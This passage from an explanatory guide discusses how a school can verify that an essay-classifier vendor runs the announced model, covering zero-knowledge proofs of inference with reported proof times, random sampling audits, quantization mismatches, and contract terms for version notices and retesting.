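4. It answers a series of random challenges about those results. Many proof systems generate the challenges from hashes, so the customer doesn't have to be online.
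5. The customer checks the answers. As *NanoZK* (2026) specifies for one such system, the customer must also check that the commitment belongs to the announced model.

The challenges work because a false equation is very unlikely to hold at a random point. For example, two different quadratic formulas can give the same value for at most two inputs. If the vendor uses the wrong formula, its result will almost certainly differ from the correct one when the challenge is a random number from a range of billions. Sumcheck, a common method, uses this fact to check a sum of about a million terms in 20 rounds.

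Checking a proof takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. The table gives some reported times, on different hardware.

| Model | Calculation | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | One image | 2.2 seconds |
| GPT-2, a small language model | One run | 21.8 seconds |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One run | 388 seconds |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens of input | 803 seconds |

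The VGG-16 figure comes from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which also cites an earlier system that took 88.3 seconds. The 7-billion-parameter figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the other two come from Xia and colleagues. At 2.2 seconds each, proofs for a million images would take one machine 25 days.

Proofs are getting faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a proof for a 500-word essay of about 700 tokens would take 11 to 17 seconds. But Sable doesn't yet hide the model, so a vendor that keeps its model secret couldn't use it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) describes one of the more practical systems as early-stage infrastructure that can't simply replace ordinary high-volume services.

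Classifiers are relatively easy to check because they read the input once and return a short answer, whereas a chatbot may generate thousands of tokens. The customer doesn't need a proof for every verdict. If a vendor uses a different model for 10 percent of requests, a random selection of 29 past requests has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. At 803 seconds each, 29 proofs would take about six and a half hours. This works only if the vendor returned exact scores at the time. If it returned only verdicts, it could run the named model on the 29 items afterwards, and the new verdicts would probably match the original ones.

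Most of these systems prove that an answer came from a whole-number version of the model, while customers normally get answers from the original. Song warns that the two versions can disagree on long inputs or close decisions, and then an honest vendor can't prove the answer it gave. The simplest solution for a classifier is to sell the whole-number version and test its accuracy.

Song's own system avoids the problem by checking random samples of the original calculation within a small tolerance. A vendor that faked half the calculations would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing 105 random checks. But under the default settings, a vendor that skipped slightly less than half could pass every time. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth would require 6.6 times as many checks and increase the work roughly in proportion. Gong and Liu point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) that a valid proof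 also doesn't guarantee that the vendor did as much computing as the model's advertised size implies.

Neither attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof is evidence of accuracy. A program that answers "human" to every essay could pass both checks. The tester has to record the model's hash or commitment in the accuracy report so that customers can confirm they are getting the model that was tested.

### Version notices and retesting

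Cai and colleagues call on providers to state exactly which version they are running, including any quantization. A buyer can add this to the contract term on advance notice of changes. A useful notice contains:

- the new version's name and hash;
- what has changed, including the threshold and the code that prepares the input;
- the vendor's results for both versions on the same items;
- the date of the change and how long the old version will remain available.

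The notice period should be longer than the buyer's test takes. If a school needs two weeks to run its essays through the classifier and review the results, 30 days is reasonable. The contract should let the vendor make urgent security fixes immediately but require it to notify customers the same day.

The school can check some changes without a full retest. If the vendor has changed only the threshold, the school can apply the new one to its saved scores. If the vendor has changed the model, the school can run both versions on recent essays, even if it doesn't know who wrote them. Their accuracy can't differ by more than the share of essays on which their verdicts differ. If the versions agree on all 299 essays in a random sample, the school can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on less than 1 percent of recent essays, and so that accuracy on those essays has changed by less than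 one percentage point.

That may still be too much for a claim about rare errors, because the false-positive rate could have risen from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The school would then need to repeat the test on essays it knows humans wrote. It should also repeat the test if the two versions disagree often or the vendor has added a new use, such as checking essays in another language.

To catch unannounced changes, the school can resubmit a few old essays each month and compare the scores. If changes are equally likely on any day, it will find a change about two weeks late on average. The school should also save the version number and date with every verdict, so that if a version turns out to be faulty, it can find the pupils that version flagged and review their cases.
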